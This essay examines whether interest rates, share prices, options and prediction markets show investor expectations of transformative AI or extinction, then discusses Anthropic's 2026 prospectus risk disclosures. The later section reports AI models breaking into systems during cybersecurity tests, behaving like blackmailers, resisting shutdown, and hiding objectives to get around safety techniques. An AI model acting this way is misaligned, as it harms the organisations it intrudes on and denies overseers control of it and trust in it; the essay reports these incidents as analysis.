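The value of a delay depends on how likely explosive growth and extinction are, and forecasters disagree widely about both. Financial markets are another possible source of evidence, because investors who misjudge the future lose money. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term interest rates would give the clearest signal. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer later or to die before they can spend their savings. If many people saved less, borrowers would have to offer more to attract money, so either expectation should raise interest rates.

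### The interest-rate rule

The argument concerns *real* interest rates, meaning what a lender earns after inflation. Suppose someone is deciding whether to save one more dollar for a year. Saving it means giving up a dollar's worth of consumption now. In return, the saver gets 1 + r dollars next year, where r is the real interest rate. Three things make next year's money less attractive:

- impatience, ρ (rho), the rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later
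- the chance x that everyone is dead by then
- growth, g, because an extra dollar matters less to a richer person.

With the standard utility function, the value of an extra dollar is 1/c^γ, where c is consumption and γ (gamma) is risk aversion. If consumption grows by g, an extra dollar next year is worth 1/(1 + g)^γ as much as one today. People save until the last dollar is worth the same either way, so

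1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^γ / (1 − x).

For small numbers this is approximately

r = ρ + x + γ × g.

Economists call the version without x the Ramsey rule. With impatience of 1 percent, it gives these real interest rates:

| Growth per year | Extinction risk per year | Real rate if γ = 1 | Real rate if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 3% | 5% |
| 2% | 2% | 5% | 7% |
| 10% | 0 | 11% | 21% |
| 10% | 2% | 13% | 23% |

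Chow and colleagues use growth of 30 percent as their benchmark for transformative AI, which gives a real rate of 31 percent if γ is 1. The yield on a long-term bond is roughly the average of the yearly rates until it matures. If investors were sure that growth would jump from 2 to 10 percent in 20 years, a 30-year bond should already yield about 5.7 percent.

Investors would push interest rates up if they expected either extinction or abundance, so a high rate could not show which one they expected. But a low rate would be evidence against both.

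### Does the rule fit the evidence?

Chow and colleagues compared professional forecasts of ten-year growth with ten-year real interest rates in many countries. Where they could use inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, one more percentage point of expected growth went with a real rate about 0.6 points higher. In a larger group of countries, where they had to estimate real rates by subtracting forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields, the rate was 0.19 points higher. They put more trust in comparing changes in forecasts with changes in rates, which gave estimates from about 0.2 to 1, with an average of 0.53.

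So real interest rates seem to rise with expected growth, as the rule implies, but they may respond only about half as strongly as they would if γ were 1. An increase in growth from 2 to 10 percent would then raise real rates by about 4 points rather than 8. Changes in growth forecasts also explained at most a tenth of the changes in interest rates. The forecasts covered ordinary differences in growth, so applying the results to growth of 30 percent means extrapolating far beyond the data.

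Chow and colleagues rely on studies of individuals to judge how people would respond to extinction risk. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. There is much less evidence about dangers to a whole population. A dying person may still save for their children, but extinction would remove that reason too.

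### What bond yields say now

In an interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said that the 30-year real interest rate in the United States was 2.75 percent on 31 March 2026. This was its highest level in 20 to 25 years, but it is close to the 3 percent that the rule gives for ordinary growth and no extinction risk. Halperin concluded that markets are not confident that growth will reach 30 percent, or even 10 percent, within the next couple of decades. He thought it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expected 5 percent.

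Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in an online post in January 2023. They said long-term rates were low either because transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or because markets were badly underestimating it.

Third, investors may take the risk seriously but consider it fairly unlikely. Suppose they put the chance of extinction within 30 years at 10 percent. A 30-year bond then has a 10 percent chance of being worthless to its owner, so its price should be 10 percent lower. That adds only 0.35 percentage points to its yearly yield over the 30 years. A 10 percent chance of enormous growth could add at most the same amount, because even in the best case, growth could only make an extra dollar worthless to people who already had everything.

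| Chance of extinction within 30 years | Increase in the 30-year real yield (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.17 |
| 10% | 0.35 |
| 25% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 7.7 |

Halperin estimates that long-term interest rates have risen by 3 to 4 percentage points since the worst of the Covid-19 pandemic, probably because of inflation and the response of central banks. An increase of 0.35 points would be impossible to detect within a rise that large. Bond yields are therefore good evidence that most investors do not think explosive growth or extinction is nearly certain, but they are almost no help in telling whether investors put the risk of extinction at 1 percent or 10 percent.

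### Other things that move bond yields

Yields on US government bonds (Treasuries) also depend on how safe investors think the debt is. In *America's Risky Debt*, Lustig (2026) argues that investors pay less extra for the safety of Treasuries than they used to, and that prices now fall on bad news about the government's budget. *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (Axios, 2026) lists inflation and doubts about the central bank's credibility as further reasons for rising yields.

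AI companies can also raise interest rates by borrowing, even if everyone expects AI to be no more important than the railways. They were investing $750 billion to $850 billion a year by June, according to an investor quoted in Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that US companies with good credit ratings issued about $1.7 trillion of bonds from January to July, about 27 percent more than a year earlier. Ed Yardeni, a Wall Street strategist, thinks the government had to pay higher interest because investors bought these bonds instead of Treasuries.

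All these pressures raise yields. If they account for part of the 2.75 percent, AI can account for even less of it, which strengthens Halperin's conclusion.

Other forces could hide a belief in transformative AI by lowering yields. One is uncertainty, because people save more when they fear that things could go badly. If growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of s, the rule gains another term:

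r = ρ + x + γ × g − ½ × γ² × s².

With γ at 2, a standard deviation of 10 percentage points lowers the rate by 2 points. Rates might also stay low if growth did not make an extra dollar less valuable. Chow and colleagues mention two ways this could happen. AI might keep inventing new things that people badly want to buy, or people might care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's. In either case, a risk of extinction would still raise rates.

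The most serious problem is that the gains might go to a few people. Interest rates depend on how fast bond buyers expect their own consumption to grow, not on growth in the whole economy. If the economy grew by 11 percent a year but bond buyers expected their consumption to fall by 2 percent a year because AI was taking their jobs, the rule with γ at 1 would give a real rate of −1 percent. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model of this kind. According to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero.

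Low yields are therefore evidence that AI will not soon make most savers much richer. They are weaker evidence against the possibility that AI will make its owners rich and most other people poorer.

### What happens to yields when a new model comes out?

Changes in yields might be easier to interpret than their level, since debt and inflation do not usually change just because an AI company releases a model. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The July 2026 version tracks yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after it, and also uses a shorter window of 15 days.

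Bond yields fell around the release of new models, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had already tried the model, and it lasted for weeks. The rule predicts that yields should rise if investors take a new model as a sign of faster growth or greater danger.

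To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi picked random dates from the same years 5,000 times and measured how yields moved around them. After they corrected for testing many bonds, random dates would produce a change this large about 4 percent of the time in the 15-day window and about 13 percent in the 30-day window. This is fairly good evidence of a short-term fall, but weaker evidence that it lasted six weeks. More than half of the releases were in 2025, so many of the windows overlap.

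They then divided the releases using Metaculus, a forecasting website. Forecasters moved their median date for general AI closer at about the time of 17 releases and further away at about the time of the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases that seemed to show faster progress, which makes it more likely that AI news caused the fall. Leaving out any single release changed little, but leaving out certain sets of two or three made the result statistically insignificant.

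Under the simplest model, falling yields mean that investors became less optimistic about growth, or less convinced that AI would bring either extinction or unlimited abundance. With γ at 2, the average release would have cut expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly chance of one of those outcomes by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the total is 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of probability. This is hard to believe, because investors in 2022 would have had to expect either unusually high growth or a nearly 3 percent chance each year that money would stop mattering. Other forces would also have had to raise yields by more than the releases lowered them, since the 30-year real yield was unusually high by March 2026.

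Extinction risk alone cannot explain the fall. Ordinary and inflation-linked Treasuries would be equally worthless after extinction, so a change in that risk should not alter their relative price. Andrews and Farboodi found that it did change for long-term bonds, which suggests that investors also came to expect lower inflation.

Several other explanations allow investors to be optimistic about AI:

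| Explanation | Why yields would fall after good news about AI |
|---|---|
| Unequal gains (Maresca) | The people who buy bonds expect AI to leave them worse off |
| Extra saving (Ricardo Caballero) | Rich households gain most from AI, and they save much of what they gain |
| Safer government debt (Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron) | Faster growth brings in more tax, so the government is less likely to have trouble paying |

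Kung, Lustig and Paron set out the last of these explanations in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. If they are right, the price of insurance against a US government default should fall when yields do. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern of this kind, which counts somewhat against the explanation.

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell around the release of closed models, which only their developers can run, but rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download. One possible reason is that open models spread the gains more widely, which would fit Maresca's explanation.

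People have drawn opposite conclusions from the study about whether investors expect transformative AI. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) introduced the first version of the study with the word "No", whereas Andrews and Farboodi now conclude that investors may take the possibility seriously. Both can cite the same fall in yields. The results are good evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but they do not show whether those investors expect it to make people richer or poorer, or to cause human extinction.

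### Why share prices are harder to read

The high share prices of AI companies might seem to prove that investors expect an economic explosion. But a share's price depends on the interest rate as well as on profits. If dividends grow at a constant rate g, a standard formula gives

price = next year's dividend / (r − g).

This formula leaves out the extra return that investors demand for risk. If impatience is 1 percent and γ is 2, growth of 2 percent gives an interest rate of 5 percent, so a share costs about 33 times its dividend. Growth of 10 percent gives a rate of 21 percent, so the share costs only about 9 times its dividend. Faster growth makes future profits larger, but people who expect to be richer care less about them. If γ is 1, the two effects cancel out and the share costs 100 times its dividend at either growth rate.

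Chow and colleagues point out that an AI company may also fail to keep the profits from its inventions. Competitors might copy them, or a government might take over the company. The company that benefits most may not have sold shares to the public yet. Extinction would make every share worthless, so the risk of it lowers prices while hopes of profit raise them.

Companies' AI spending seems to signal more optimism than bond yields do. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, Wachter and Wachter (2026) argue in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* that the amount large technology companies invest in AI makes sense only if growth will be high, though with a great deal of uncertainty. The people who decide on this spending may simply be more optimistic than bond buyers.

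### AI shares as insurance

People might also buy AI shares because they are afraid of AI. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, models this in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026). In his model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity" that makes the economy 50 percent larger but halves ordinary households' share of it, so their consumption falls by a quarter (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75). The biggest winners own private stakes in AI that households cannot buy, so households buy publicly traded AI shares as partial insurance.

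In Chen's example, the singularity raises the dividends of AI shares 3.2-fold and those of other shares only 1.2-fold. With a risk aversion of 4, an extra dollar is also worth about 3.2 times as much to a household that has just lost a quarter of its consumption. AI shares therefore pay most when households most need the money, which makes them worth buying at a high price:

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares: price relative to dividend | Other shares: price relative to dividend |
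|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0 | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

The risk of extinction makes AI shares less valuable as insurance against job loss, because nobody would be left to collect the payout. A rise in AI share prices could therefore mean that investors had become more worried about losing their jobs or less worried about extinction.

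Chen's numbers illustrate the mechanism rather than estimate its size, and investors who simply expected large profits would also pay high prices. The two explanations differ in what they predict about returns. People accept a low average return on insurance, so if Chen is right, AI shares should on average earn less than other shares of similar risk as long as no singularity happens. It could take decades of data to tell. (AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper from Chen's outline. Chen says in the preface that one proposition, about when households would want to block AI, is incorrect unless the model leaves out extinction risk. The prices above do not depend on it.)

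### Should people who fear extinction bet on it?

Tyler Cowen thinks people who predict disaster should be willing to bet on it. In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), he objected to the claim that the disaster would come as a complete surprise. If share prices never fall beforehand, then neither the arguments nor the events leading up to the disaster will have persuaded the investors who set prices. Cowen found it odd for people to predict that their own ideas would fail to convince.

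In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (August 2026), he suggested that worriers keep their ordinary investments and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that pay out only if the market falls a long way. A put option is the right to sell at a fixed price. For example, if a share index stands at 100, the right to sell it at 60 might cost 0.5. If the index falls to 40, the option is worth 20, or 40 times what it cost.

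The science writer Tom Chivers had argued that such a trade would be pointless. His median expectation is that AI will greatly help the economy, but he sees a smaller chance that it kills everyone. Suppose that a share costs $100, and that there is a 90 percent chance that AI raises its value to $150 and a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. The share is worth $135 on average, so an investor who believes this should buy it. This is also a reply to Cowen's earlier point, because investors who accept a 10 percent extinction risk can still push share prices up.

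Matthew Yglesias makes a similar reply in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026). The investment advice he has heard from people worried about AI safety was mostly optimistic, such as to buy shares in the chip company Nvidia. He argues that, for an investor, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. According to Strange Loop Canon, a blog on economics and technology, people usually answer the challenge by saying either "We bought Nvidia" or that nobody can trade on an event this hard to foresee.

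Bets on rising prices do not satisfy Cowen, because they usually earn a normal return even if the buyer is wrong about AI. He also argues that most bad scenarios include a period of visible catastrophe, when options would pay out before everyone died. That is plausible for a war or an engineered virus. Markets can also react to frightening stories about AI. In February 2026 a widely read essay described a scenario in which AI causes mass unemployment by 2028. Share prices fell at about the same time, though nobody has shown that the essay caused the drop.

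Declining to buy options that pay off in a market crash is weak evidence that someone does not believe in the risk of extinction. Suppose an option pays 40 times its cost, and ordinary crashes alone would make it pay off in 2.5 percent of years, which makes the price fair. Someone who expects a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, and thinks markets would crash first in half of those cases, should put the chance of a payoff at 3 percent. The option is then worth 20 percent more than it costs. But sellers usually charge more than the fair price for protection against a crash, which could cancel the whole advantage. The money would also be less useful to someone with only months to live, unless they could spend it on preventing the disaster.

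A sceptic and a worrier can bet directly on extinction if the sceptic pays first. The sceptic lends the worrier $1,000 today, and the worrier repays it with interest in ten years if humanity has survived. A worrier who puts the risk of extinction over the decade at 10 percent should be willing to pay about one percentage point a year more than the ordinary interest rate. Many people already borrow on worse terms, so a worrier's agreement to the bet would be little evidence of what they believe.

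### Why markets might not correct a mistake

If investors do underestimate AI, someone who knows better could bet that long-term real interest rates will rise, which should happen whether AI brings abundance or extinction. The bet would pay off before any extinction only if other investors changed their minds in time. A 30-year bond that pays everything at maturity loses about 26 percent of its value if its yield rises by one point, and gains about 35 percent if the yield falls by one point. A fund manager who bet against such bonds and was right about the next 15 years could therefore lose a third of the stake first, and clients might withdraw their money long before the bet paid off.

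Even bets on AI's success can be hard to hold. Cowen noted in an article about AI's progress that Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that specialises in AI, lost $35 billion in two weeks in July 2026.

Because of these difficulties, prices may be wrong, but investors could as easily be too optimistic about AI as too pessimistic. The difficulties matter less for predictions of abundance than for predictions of extinction, because someone who correctly predicts an economic boom can expect to be alive to enjoy the profits.

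### The case for prediction markets

Bond yields reflect the combined effects of growth, extinction risk, inequality and government debt. A prediction market can instead measure expectations about one event at a time, using a contract that pays $1 if the event happens. A price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30 percent.

A contract on extinction itself would not work because nobody could collect the payout. Its price should be close to zero whether the true risk is 1 percent or 50 percent. Contracts on earlier events would be more useful because traders could collect their winnings. They could bet, for example, on whether US growth will exceed 5 percent in any year before 2032, or whether an AI company will report that its research sped up without extra computing power. The prices would show which step in the argument traders doubted.

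Metaculus already asks some of these questions, but its forecasters do not bet money. In June 2026 its question about when general AI will arrive had more than 1,900 participants, while its question about when world output will grow by more than 30 percent in a year had only 144. Since autumn 2023 its forecasters have put the chance of human-level AI before 2040 above 95 percent. Bond yields have stayed in their normal range, so bond investors seem either to disagree or to doubt that such AI would soon make people much richer. A real-money market on economic growth could help to distinguish these two explanations.

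Markets could also help compare policies. Traders could bet on the chance of a serious AI accident if governments require a waiting period before companies use new models, and separately on the chance if they do not. But governments might require a waiting period only after learning that the danger was high, so the contract that assumes a waiting period could cost more even if the waiting period reduced the danger.

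Long deadlines cause a simpler problem. If savers can earn 4 percent a year elsewhere, a dollar in ten years is worth 68 cents today, so a contract that pays a dollar in ten years if an event happens would sell for about 64 cents, even if the event had a 95 percent chance. An exchange can fix this by paying interest on the money that traders deposit. It could also offer a new contract every year on what will happen in the next two years, which would show how expectations were changing.

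## What are investors told about self-improving AI and extinction?

A company that sells shares to the US public must describe its main risks in a prospectus, which it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form S-1. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, just over three weeks before it completed the largest share sale in history. The company told investors in the prospectus that AI might endanger humanity, while asking them to fund more of it.

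### How Anthropic words the danger

Anthropic wrote that "sufficiently advanced AI systems" could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if companies do not develop and run them with appropriate safeguards. The full passage appears in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Anthropic attributes the concern to people "both within our organization" and outside it, and thinks the danger is greatest if someone misuses, copies or weaponises AI or lets it act with little supervision. The passage does not state whether the company itself shares the concern, or how likely it thinks such an outcome is. (The phrase about existential risks was no surprise by then, since Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) had revealed it four weeks earlier.)

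In another passage, which is closer to the economists' argument about misalignment, Anthropic warns that AI systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" because of misaligned aims, badly specified objectives or self-preservation. Neither passage describes AI taking control of the land and energy that people need, the step that leads from misbehaviour to extinction. Anthropic is just as vague about the promised benefits. It says AI could "greatly increase economic growth rates" and change the economy more than electricity or the internet did, but doesn't give a growth rate.

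The length of the risk warnings in Anthropic's prospectus is a poor measure of danger, although journalists emphasized it. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) reports that risks fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, which also develops AI. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) counts 69,800 words, about four and a half times as many as Meta used when it went public. However, Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words, and many of Anthropic's pages are about ordinary problems such as its dependence on a few large customers.

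The reports of past incidents are more informative. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed system settings and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing aims of their own or trying to evade oversight. It also reported that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and resisted being shut down.

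### Why insurers might not be able to pay

Anthropic also warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

This follows from how insurance works. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance every year of a fire that costs $300,000. The insurer can expect about ten fires a year, costing $3 million in total, and can cover them by charging each owner a little over $300 a year. Now suppose the houses stand in one valley, and the danger is instead a 1 in 1,000 chance every year of a flood that destroys them all. The average yearly cost is the same, but a flood would leave the insurer owing $3 billion at once, about a thousand years of premiums. A cyberattack or an epidemic that AI made possible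 would be more like the flood.

Shareholders would not have to pay the rest of the bill, because they can lose only what they invested. Most of it would fall on the victims as an external cost. The insurance warning is therefore useful to people outside the company as well as to investors. The warning does not really apply to extinction, because no one would be left to claim on a policy.

### AI that builds AI, as a hazard and as the plan

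Anthropic tells investors that its models write a growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". If these models were misaligned, they could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into the training of later models. Nolan adds that the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their objectives, and that Anthropic expects this may make alignment harder to measure. These warnings describe a feedback loop in which a flaw in one generation of AI passes to the next, which the economic growth models leave out.

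In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading of the filing that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Investors therefore face two opposite risks. Anthropic may be unable to make its models safe if self-improvement is too fast. It may also lose customers to another company if self-improvement is too slow. Anthropic has to list both risks in its prospectus, but it does not have to explain which it would accept when it cannot avoid both.

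In an amendment to the filing on 2 November, Anthropic wrote that its next models might soon cross the threshold for AI-driven acceleration in its safety policy, although no existing model had done so, according to Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*. Anthropic also admitted that it had not noticed a large increase in the speed of its research when it happened, and might miss another, according to a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). The same report says Anthropic did not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, and was considering a change to its policy to keep people in charge of development.

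The admission matters more than the forecast because a waiting period, or any other limit on self-improvement, works only if the company knows when self-improvement has sped up. METR had already found that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration, and Ajeya Cotra thought the company had crossed the threshold before the amendment said it might soon do so.

### What a risk factor is

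The SEC's rules require a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares "speculative or risky". The Supreme Court has held that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Under the court's 1988 decision in *Basic v. Levinson*, whether an event that may never happen is material depends on both its probability and its size.

Under that test, an extremely unlikely disaster can be material. A 0.1 percent chance of losing everything in a $1.5 trillion company is an expected loss of $1.5 billion, which many investors would want to know about. At 20 percent, the expected loss is $300 billion. A careful lawyer would include the warning in both cases, so it does not help a reader judge whether the chance is 0.1 or 20 percent. The rules do not require companies to estimate the probability of each risk, and few companies volunteer a number that could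 later prove wrong.

Companies also have good reason to warn too much. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sell the shares if the filing contains a material falsehood or a misleading omission. The company cannot defend itself by showing that it acted in good faith. An unnecessary warning, however, rarely harms the company.

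A company can also mislead investors by describing a past event as a mere possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for warning of possible security problems without revealing that it had already found one. Alphabet later paid $350 million to settle the case. This may help explain why Anthropic reported its models' break-ins, and its own failure to notice an acceleration, as past events.

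The rules also ask companies to explain how each risk affects the company or its shares. This produces some strange sentences, in which a danger to everyone ends as a problem for the business. Ortutay's quotations from the filing include these:

| Danger that Anthropic describes | Harm to the business |
|---|---|
| Its models improve too fast for its safety measures | More safety incidents, regulatory intervention and damage to its reputation |
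| Any company's advanced AI causes a serious accident | Public backlash and sweeping regulation |
| AI-assisted research outruns its ability to evaluate new models | An adverse effect on its business |

The form is about losses to investors, so this wording is not evidence that Anthropic cares only about its reputation. But it leaves out the most important part of the harm. A reader who knew about AI only from the right-hand column might think the worst possible outcome was a year of poor financial results for AI companies.

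### What Anthropic's staff had written in September

Some people at Anthropic had been much less cautious a few weeks earlier. In the second week of September, a researcher named Coxon resigned and warned that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, agreed. According to the news site The State of AI, Hubinger put the chance of extinction within the decade above 10 percent and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

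The State of AI pointed out that Anthropic would soon have to state its own view of these risks in a legal document signed by its officers and directors. Until then, Anthropic had been able to talk about existential risk with few consequences, and doing so had helped to distinguish it from its competitors. The resulting passage includes neither Hubinger's number nor Amodei's. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Both numbers were already public, so investors would have little basis for complaining that Anthropic had hidden them.

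The 10 percent figure is also one employee's estimate rather than a company finding. Hubinger did not derive it from a model that others could check, and another employee might have said 1 percent. The statement that there was no plan for aligning superintelligence is more useful to an investor than the percentage because it describes the current state of the company's own work.

The day after Hubinger's reply, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) satirised the lawyers' difficulties with twelve mock risk factors for AI companies. In the first, the company cannot guarantee that its products will not cause civilisation to collapse, a risk its management accepts for the sake of its noble mission. A "Calamity Calibration Committee" of the board keeps the end of the world under review. In another, the company admits that it is the one doing the hacking, and another concerns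 its dependence on one unpopular leader. Six weeks later, the risks in Anthropic's real prospectus included unauthorised access by its models and possible damage to the company from Amodei's reputation.

### Candour, legal protection, marketing or understatement?

Mills calls the prospectus "an unusually candid warning" and considers Anthropic the first company in modern times to go to such extremes. Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Research whom Ortutay interviewed, attributed the candor to the rules, which require any company that wants to sell shares on a US exchange to be this open. The passages on past incidents support Mills to some extent, because they are specific and embarrassing, and outsiders could disprove them if they were false. But the Alphabet case suggests that leaving them out would have been risky.

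Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list a great many risks. Routine legal protection therefore explains the length of the risk section well, but not why it mentions the end of humanity, which companies don't do out of legal habit. In the same article, another expert said, "This is not an ordinary technology risk."

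Sceptics suspect that such statements are marketing. IT之家 reports their argument that a prospectus also advertises the company, and that few things sound more impressive than an AI about to improve itself. Ortutay similarly writes that Anthropic uses safety to attract business customers. The marketing explanation fits the passages on self-improvement better than those on blackmail or on safeguards that people have already bypassed. A company that only wanted to impress investors could have chosen a better example than a break-in, although even a break-in shows that a model is capable.

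Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic *understated* the danger. He objects that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. In his view, Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He says it also played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. For example, he understood that most of the slowdown it favoured would depend on the rest of the industry, yet a month later it unilaterally delayed training a model.

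Mowshowitz seems right about extinction, because "concerns have been raised" is a weak description of a risk that the chief executive puts at 10 percent or more. The prospectus is much franker about hacking and about AI that evades its safeguards. Readers disagree about the prospectus mostly because they draw on different pages of it, and lawyers had reason to approve both the frank pages and the vague ones.

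DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity.”* (2026) objects that even an entirely honest prospectus leaves people exposed to a danger they were never asked to accept, because the law requires a company to warn the people who buy its shares, but everyone else faces the same danger. An investor who dislikes the risk can protect their money by not buying shares, but they could still be killed.

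### How the shares sold

Investors bought the shares despite the warnings. Anthropic had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share. On 18 November it set the price at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). On the same day, the Future of Life Institute publicised its statement condemning the company's pursuit of self-improvement. The sale raised $81.3 billion, breaking the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic (2026) announced two days later that the banks had used their option to buy another 147 million shares, bringing the total to about $93.5 billion.

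Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. They opened at $111.50, fell to about $97 within half an hour and closed at $97.17, while the Nasdaq index lost 2.3 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) adds that US share indexes were at seven-month lows.

The buyers may still have taken the risk of extinction seriously, as in the earlier example of a $100 share. If an investor would pay $83 with no such risk, a 10 percent chance of extinction before the share paid anything would lower the offer only to about $75, which was within the range Anthropic had first proposed. The price fell by more than this discount in the first half hour of trading.

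OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus. Parekh (2026), writing in *AI* in late October, expected it to sell shares in 2027. Its lawyers can now cite Anthropic's prospectus as a precedent for mentioning extinction. If they leave it out, investors may ask why two companies with such similar products disagree about whether those products could cause human extinction.

### What other financial readers learn

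Some economists who write for a financial audience treat extinction as a scenario. In June 2025 Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a chart of US output per person since 1870, with several possible future paths. One stays close to the old trend, and another is slightly higher because of AI. A third rises steeply in a benign singularity, and a fourth drops to zero because humanity is extinct. Wynne and Derr saw little evidence for giving much weight to either extreme, and did not estimate the probability of either.

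The chart attracted attention because a central bank drew it, but showing extinction as one of four paths does not mean it is as likely as the others. The chart is still more informative than a warning without a scenario because it shows that outcomes could range from unlimited wealth to extinction. An ordinary forecast such as "2.5 percent growth" leaves out that range.

*The Economist* has covered both the risk of extinction from AI and AI's possible economic effects. In July 2023 it reported on a forecasting tournament in which the typical AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, about eight times the typical superforecaster's figure. Its briefing two years later, *What if AI made the world's economic growth explode?*, was mainly about how explosive growth would affect wages, investment and interest rates. Both articles are reasonable on their own terms,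 but someone who read only the second would learn far more about investing in a boom than about the risk of extinction.

Investment research usually reduces the danger to a narrower issue. Before Anthropic's prospectus appeared, PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, scored Anthropic 8.0 for "governance optionality", with a possible range of 5.5 to 8.5 once the prospectus was public. The score depended on questions such as whether Dario and Daniela Amodei would control the company through special shares, and whether its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect Anthropic's public mission, would keep its status. These questions bear on safety because they determine who could stop a dangerous project. But the score measures how clear and flexible the company's control is, so a company with equally clear rules and a far more dangerous product would get the same score.

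The prospectus answered some of PitchBook's questions. According to Mowshowitz, the founders will largely run Anthropic through a special share, and together with the employees they can overrule the trust. The trust takes over once enough founders have left. He considers the trust a good body for governance but not for AI safety. An investor worried about extinction should therefore care more about the founders' judgement than about the trust.

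Bank research often leaves out extinction. In a widely quoted 2023 report, economists at Goldman Sachs, the bank that later led Anthropic's share sale, estimated that generative AI could raise world output by 7 percent over ten years. They considered how much work AI could save and how many jobs it could affect, and assumed that people would survive to do the rest. That assumption is sensible in a study of office software, but it makes the estimate conditional on survival. If the chance of extinction over the decade were 7 percent, expected output would be slightly lower with AI than without it, since 0.93 × 1.07 is just under one.

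Fund managers can be blunter in person. In May 2025, the hedge fund manager Paul Tudor Jones told CNBC that a panellist at a private technology conference had put the chance of AI killing half of humanity within 20 years at 10 percent. This estimate is second-hand and concerns a catastrophe rather than extinction, but it gives investors a number to debate, which none of the risk factors does.

### Why valuations leave extinction out

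Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) notes how hard it is for public investors to weigh this technology's promise against its dangers. Analysts often value a company by its expected future payments to shareholders, as in the last section's dividend formula, and this method could include extinction in principle. Suppose a company will pay shareholders $1 billion next year, its payments will grow by 5 percent a year, and investors require a 10 percent return. The company is worth $20 billion. If there is a 1 percent chance every year that everyone dies, the company is worth about $16.4 billion.

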